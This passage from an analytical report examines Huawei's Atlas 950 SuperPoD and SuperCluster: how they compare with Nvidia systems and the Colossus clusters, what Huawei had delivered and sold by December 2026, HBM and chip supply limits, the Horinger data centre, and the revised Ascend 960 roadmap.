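Nvidia's customers have less need for such a large group. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that a faster chip lets programmers keep the heaviest communication among fewer chips. Nvidia plans larger groups of 144 and 576 GPUs, but Epoch AI reports that these have probably been delayed to 2028. Nvidia had no equivalent to Huawei's design in 2026 for jobs that need thousands of closely linked chips.

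For buyers in China, the comparison with Nvidia is only partly relevant. Wraight (2026) reported in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that Nvidia's November 2026 sales forecast excluded China, and Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. A company in that position has to compare the Atlas 950 with older Huawei machines, other Chinese chips and whatever Nvidia hardware it can still get.

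The 950DT may also be competitive on price. Huawei hasn't published one, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 would give 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two would be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. The estimate leaves out electricity, on which Huawei does worse.

### The SuperCluster and Colossus

Xu said that the SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many processors as xAI's Colossus and 1.3 times the computing power. By those ratios, Colossus had about 210,000 processors and 403 EFLOPS in FP8, or 1.9 PFLOPS per processor. That is almost exactly the speed of an Nvidia H100, so Xu's comparison is with Colossus as it stood in September 2025, as a cluster of 2022 chips.

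Even then, Huawei's claim to the most powerful cluster in the world was doubtful. Tom's Hardware noted that the year before, Oracle had introduced a cluster of up to 131,072 B200s with 2.4 ZFLOPS in FP4, compared with Huawei's 1 ZFLOPS. Oracle's figure works out to 18 PFLOPS per chip, twice the B200's ordinary peak, probably because it assumes calculations in which the chip can skip half the multiplications. Without that doubling, Oracle's cluster has about 1.2 ZFLOPS, still slightly more than Huawei's.

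By late 2026 the gap was much wider. At Epoch AI's rate of half an H100 per chip, a complete SuperCluster would equal about 262,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, name SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. They estimate its capacity at about 14 times that of a Huawei site equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or roughly 1.1 million H100s. Matching it would take more than four complete SuperClusters.

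Counting in H100s compares only arithmetic speed, which is the Ascend chip's weak point. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for including memory and the links between chips when comparing hardware for inference. If Colossus 2 used only Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, it would have about 450,000 of them, each reading its memory at 8 TB per second. The SuperCluster would have more chips, but each would read its memory at half that speed, so its total memory bandwidth would be a little under 60% of Colossus 2's.

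## What had Huawei delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026, customers in China and abroad could rent Atlas 950 SuperPoDs from Huawei's cloud, and several Chinese companies were running the new chips. But the SuperPoDs on offer had 1,024 chips each, an eighth of the promised maximum. Huawei had probably also made too few 950DT chips in 2026 to fill even one SuperCluster.

### From trade fair to cloud service

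Huawei presented the SuperPoD to foreign buyers in March 2026 at MWC, the telecommunications trade fair in Barcelona. It first showed the system publicly in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*.

The working machine in Shanghai had 16 compute cabinets, each with 64 Ascend chips and 16 CPUs, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Electrical links connected the chips inside a cabinet, and optical switches connected the cabinets. 陶 puts the round-trip delay at 3 microseconds. In 2025, Xu had promised 2.1 microseconds and said the best existing technology could do was 3. Huawei may have missed its target, but Xu didn't say whether his figure was one-way or round-trip.

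In September, at its annual conference in Shanghai, Huawei said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) does not give the number in use. The 1,000 deployed SuperPoDs that Huawei mentioned at the same event were the older model with 910C chips.

Zhou Yuefeng, the head of Huawei Cloud, said at the conference that customers in China could rent the new system from 30 September and customers elsewhere from 30 November. Huawei met both dates, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

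Zhou also promised over 40 days of stable training and recovery from any fault within 10 minutes, according to Gibson's *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* (2026). "Stable" probably allows for interruptions. ChinaTechNews.com's *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for a system of about 1,000 chips. At that rate, the rented machine would fail about three times in 40 days.

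Larger systems would fail more often. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a full SuperPoD would have one about every 37 hours and a SuperCluster one every 35 minutes. If each failure stopped a job running on the whole cluster and recovery took 10 minutes, the job would be stopped for roughly a quarter of the time.

Even 300 hours may be optimistic. 陶 notes that Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, or one every three hours. At Huawei's rate, a cluster of that size would have one about every 19 hours. Some of the difference may be because Huawei counts only hardware failures.

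### An eighth of the promised machine

The cloud system has 1,024 chips and reaches 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Its FP8 speed is slightly lower than the 1.2 EFLOPS of a single NVL144 rack. The system has 256 TB of shared memory, which must include CPU memory, because 1,024 chips with 144 GB each would hold only 144 TB.

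Huawei probably had no 8,192-chip machine in commercial use by early November. 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026), a 3 November article about an award for the SuperPoD, described 1,024 chips as the full configuration and called the machine the largest SuperPoD in commercial use. Google's 9,216-chip Ironwood system is larger, so the claim about size can hold only within China. Xinhua's *(뉴스번역) 中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 공개* (2026) also gives 1,024 as the maximum for this generation. Publicity for an October exhibition in Jinan still mentioned 8,192 chips, but the machine there was another with 16 compute cabinets.

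The missing size matters because the network is the hard part. If Epoch AI's description of the design is right, Huawei has put one group of 1,024 chips on the market but has not yet shown the layer of switches that would let eight such groups work as one machine.

The 1,024-chip version uses over 4,000 optical modules, according to 快科技, or about four per chip, compared with 18 per chip in CloudMatrix 384. Fewer modules use less power and leave fewer parts to fail, but they also carry less data between cabinets unless each module is several times faster.

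快科技 also reports that the machine uses 45% of its computing power, about 1.8 times the industry average. The article doesn't name the model, the number format or the number of chips in use. Huawei claims that useful computing power grows in proportion to the number of chips, but testing this would require the same measurement on machines of several sizes.

TechNode writes only that the cloud system uses the "Ascend 950", which could mean either chip. The 950DT is more likely. In June, a Huawei Cloud executive said the company would put the 950DT on its cloud in August, ahead of the fourth-quarter date, according to TrendForce (2026). The 96 GB per chip on Huawei's product page also matches one version of the 950DT.

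Huawei has certainly delivered some 950DTs. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, opened a liquid-cooled cluster that holds up to 1,024 of them, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). DeepSeek's live-traffic figures, published in December, also come from this chip.

### Customers and orders

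The first large orders were for the 950PR, the version with slower memory. Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reported in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to buy it after successful tests. Huawei had struggled to persuade large private companies to adopt the 910C in quantity. The Information put orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent at hundreds of thousands of chips, and reported that the price had risen by 20% within weeks.

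Demand rose again in April, when DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips. Chinese internet companies then rushed to secure more of the chips, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). These orders don't show how many companies want a SuperPoD.

The state-owned telecom operators are also large buyers. 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), a summary of research by unnamed analysts, reports that China Telecom has about 10,000 chips in Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, enough to fill about ten of the 1,024-chip machines. China Mobile bought more than 72,000 Ascend chips in two rounds for 11.7 billion yuan. That is about 162,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) per chip, though 中财网 doesn't say which model China Mobile bought or whether the price includes servers.

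DeepSeek has the largest known plan. It intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek would use them to serve its models and has no current plans to train on them.

At about 1.6 kW per chip, the compute cabinets for this order would draw about 250 MW. That is consistent with The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which puts the whole site at about one gigawatt and says it could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The article also cites Bloomberg, but says the order's size and the chip model were not public and DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the plan.

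CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will buy 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and that delivery alone could take more than a year because Huawei's supply is limited. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of computing power restricts its V4 Pro service, and that it expects to cut the service's price substantially once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs arrive in large numbers.

None of these orders is large enough for a SuperCluster. Even DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would fill less than a third of one. None of the reports names a site or an opening date for a SuperCluster.

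### Renting abroad without selling abroad

Ten weeks before the overseas cloud launch, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Huawei could still offer the cloud service overseas, because a foreign customer can rent a machine that stays in China.

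A cluster in Shantou, on China's southern coast, already processes requests from foreign users and sends the answers back over China Telecom's undersea cables. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the cluster started running in mid-November with 950DTs, next to a station where the cables come ashore.

The Shantou project cost one billion yuan, or about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy 7,500 950DTs with nothing left for buildings, networking or cooling, so the cluster probably has far fewer chips than a full SuperPoD.

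IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports strong demand for Huawei's clusters in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. It cites Xu, who attributes the demand to customers wanting more than one source of AI infrastructure. Renting lets Huawei enter those markets while still being able to reassign scarce chips to Chinese customers.

### Too few chips for a SuperCluster

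Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but most of these are not the kind a SuperCluster uses. One SuperCluster contains 524,288 chips, which is about 35% of that total and over a third more than the 384,000 that 1,000 full CloudMatrix machines would contain.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
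| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The SuperCluster needs the 950DT, and Epoch AI estimates production of only 320,000 for the whole year. Even if all of them went into one SuperCluster, they would fill about 61% of it. Epoch AI calls the mix of chips uncertain, but 950DT production would have to be over 60% higher than its estimate to fill the cluster, and that would leave none for DeepSeek, China Telecom or Huawei's own cloud.

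The shortage is worse when measured in memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 GB each, not the 144 GB that Xu promised. A SuperCluster built to his specification would need about two and a half times as much HBM as all 320,000 chips contain.

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack several memory dies and connect them. US export controls have restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Huawei's remaining Samsung stacks are an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT, so Huawei uses them to make more 910Cs.

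That leaves mostly Chinese suppliers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest, CXMT, started about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI uses these estimates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so capacity that CXMT adds after July comes too late for chips finished in 2026. It also assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM and other Chinese chip designers get the rest.

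The supply of logic dies is a second limit. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Each chip has two dies, so a SuperCluster would need more than a million working dies. Epoch AI still considers memory the tighter limit in 2026. It expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to matter more by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows.

### The Horinger data centre

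Huawei's largest existing sites also show how far away a SuperCluster is. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, mainly with satellite images. These images show the cooling units on the roofs, though not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the computers can draw.

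Cottier and Bye left out one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for dense AI hardware. The four remaining buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours around spinning fans suggested that buildings were running, and they concluded that three of the four were. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in its data centre directory, puts the power of those three at 170 MW.

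To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together as fast as 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The range is wide because the method is indirect. In particular, the chip types come from sales estimates rather than from anything visible at the site.

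A complete SuperCluster would have about 262,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, more than three times the central estimate for Horinger and nearly twice the top of Horinger's range. Its compute cabinets would need almost five times as much electrical power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, including Huawei's own site in Wuhu.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028, which would still amount to little more than half a SuperCluster. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

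### The revised roadmap

At its September conference, Huawei announced a successor with half as many chips as it had originally planned for the Atlas 950. The new machine has 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, and Huawei promises 8 EFLOPS in FP8, the speed Xu had promised for 8,192 Ascend 950s. According to TechNode, Huawei plans to release the 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026) describes this schedule as several quarters earlier than previously planned.

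The machine converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the chip, a technique called near-package optics. Huawei says 5,500 of its new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save over 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip. Using fewer optical parts should also help with the unreliable links that made the Atlas 950 network difficult to build.

Huawei had originally planned a SuperPoD of 15,488 chips for this generation, due at the end of 2027. Xinhua gives 4,096 as the new maximum, but Shilov's September article on overseas sales still mentions Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips. ServerNews calls the optical machine the Atlas 960E, so it may be a separate model rather than a replacement for the 15,488-chip SuperPoD.

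Either way, customers now have less reason to buy an 8,192-chip Atlas 950. Those who want 8 EFLOPS in one machine could wait for the newer one, which needs half as many chips and a smaller network. But the newer machine won't ease the memory shortage, because its 4,096 chips have about 1 PB of HBM in total. That is nearly as much as Xu promised for the full Atlas 950 and about a third more than 8,192 of the 96 GB chips would hold.
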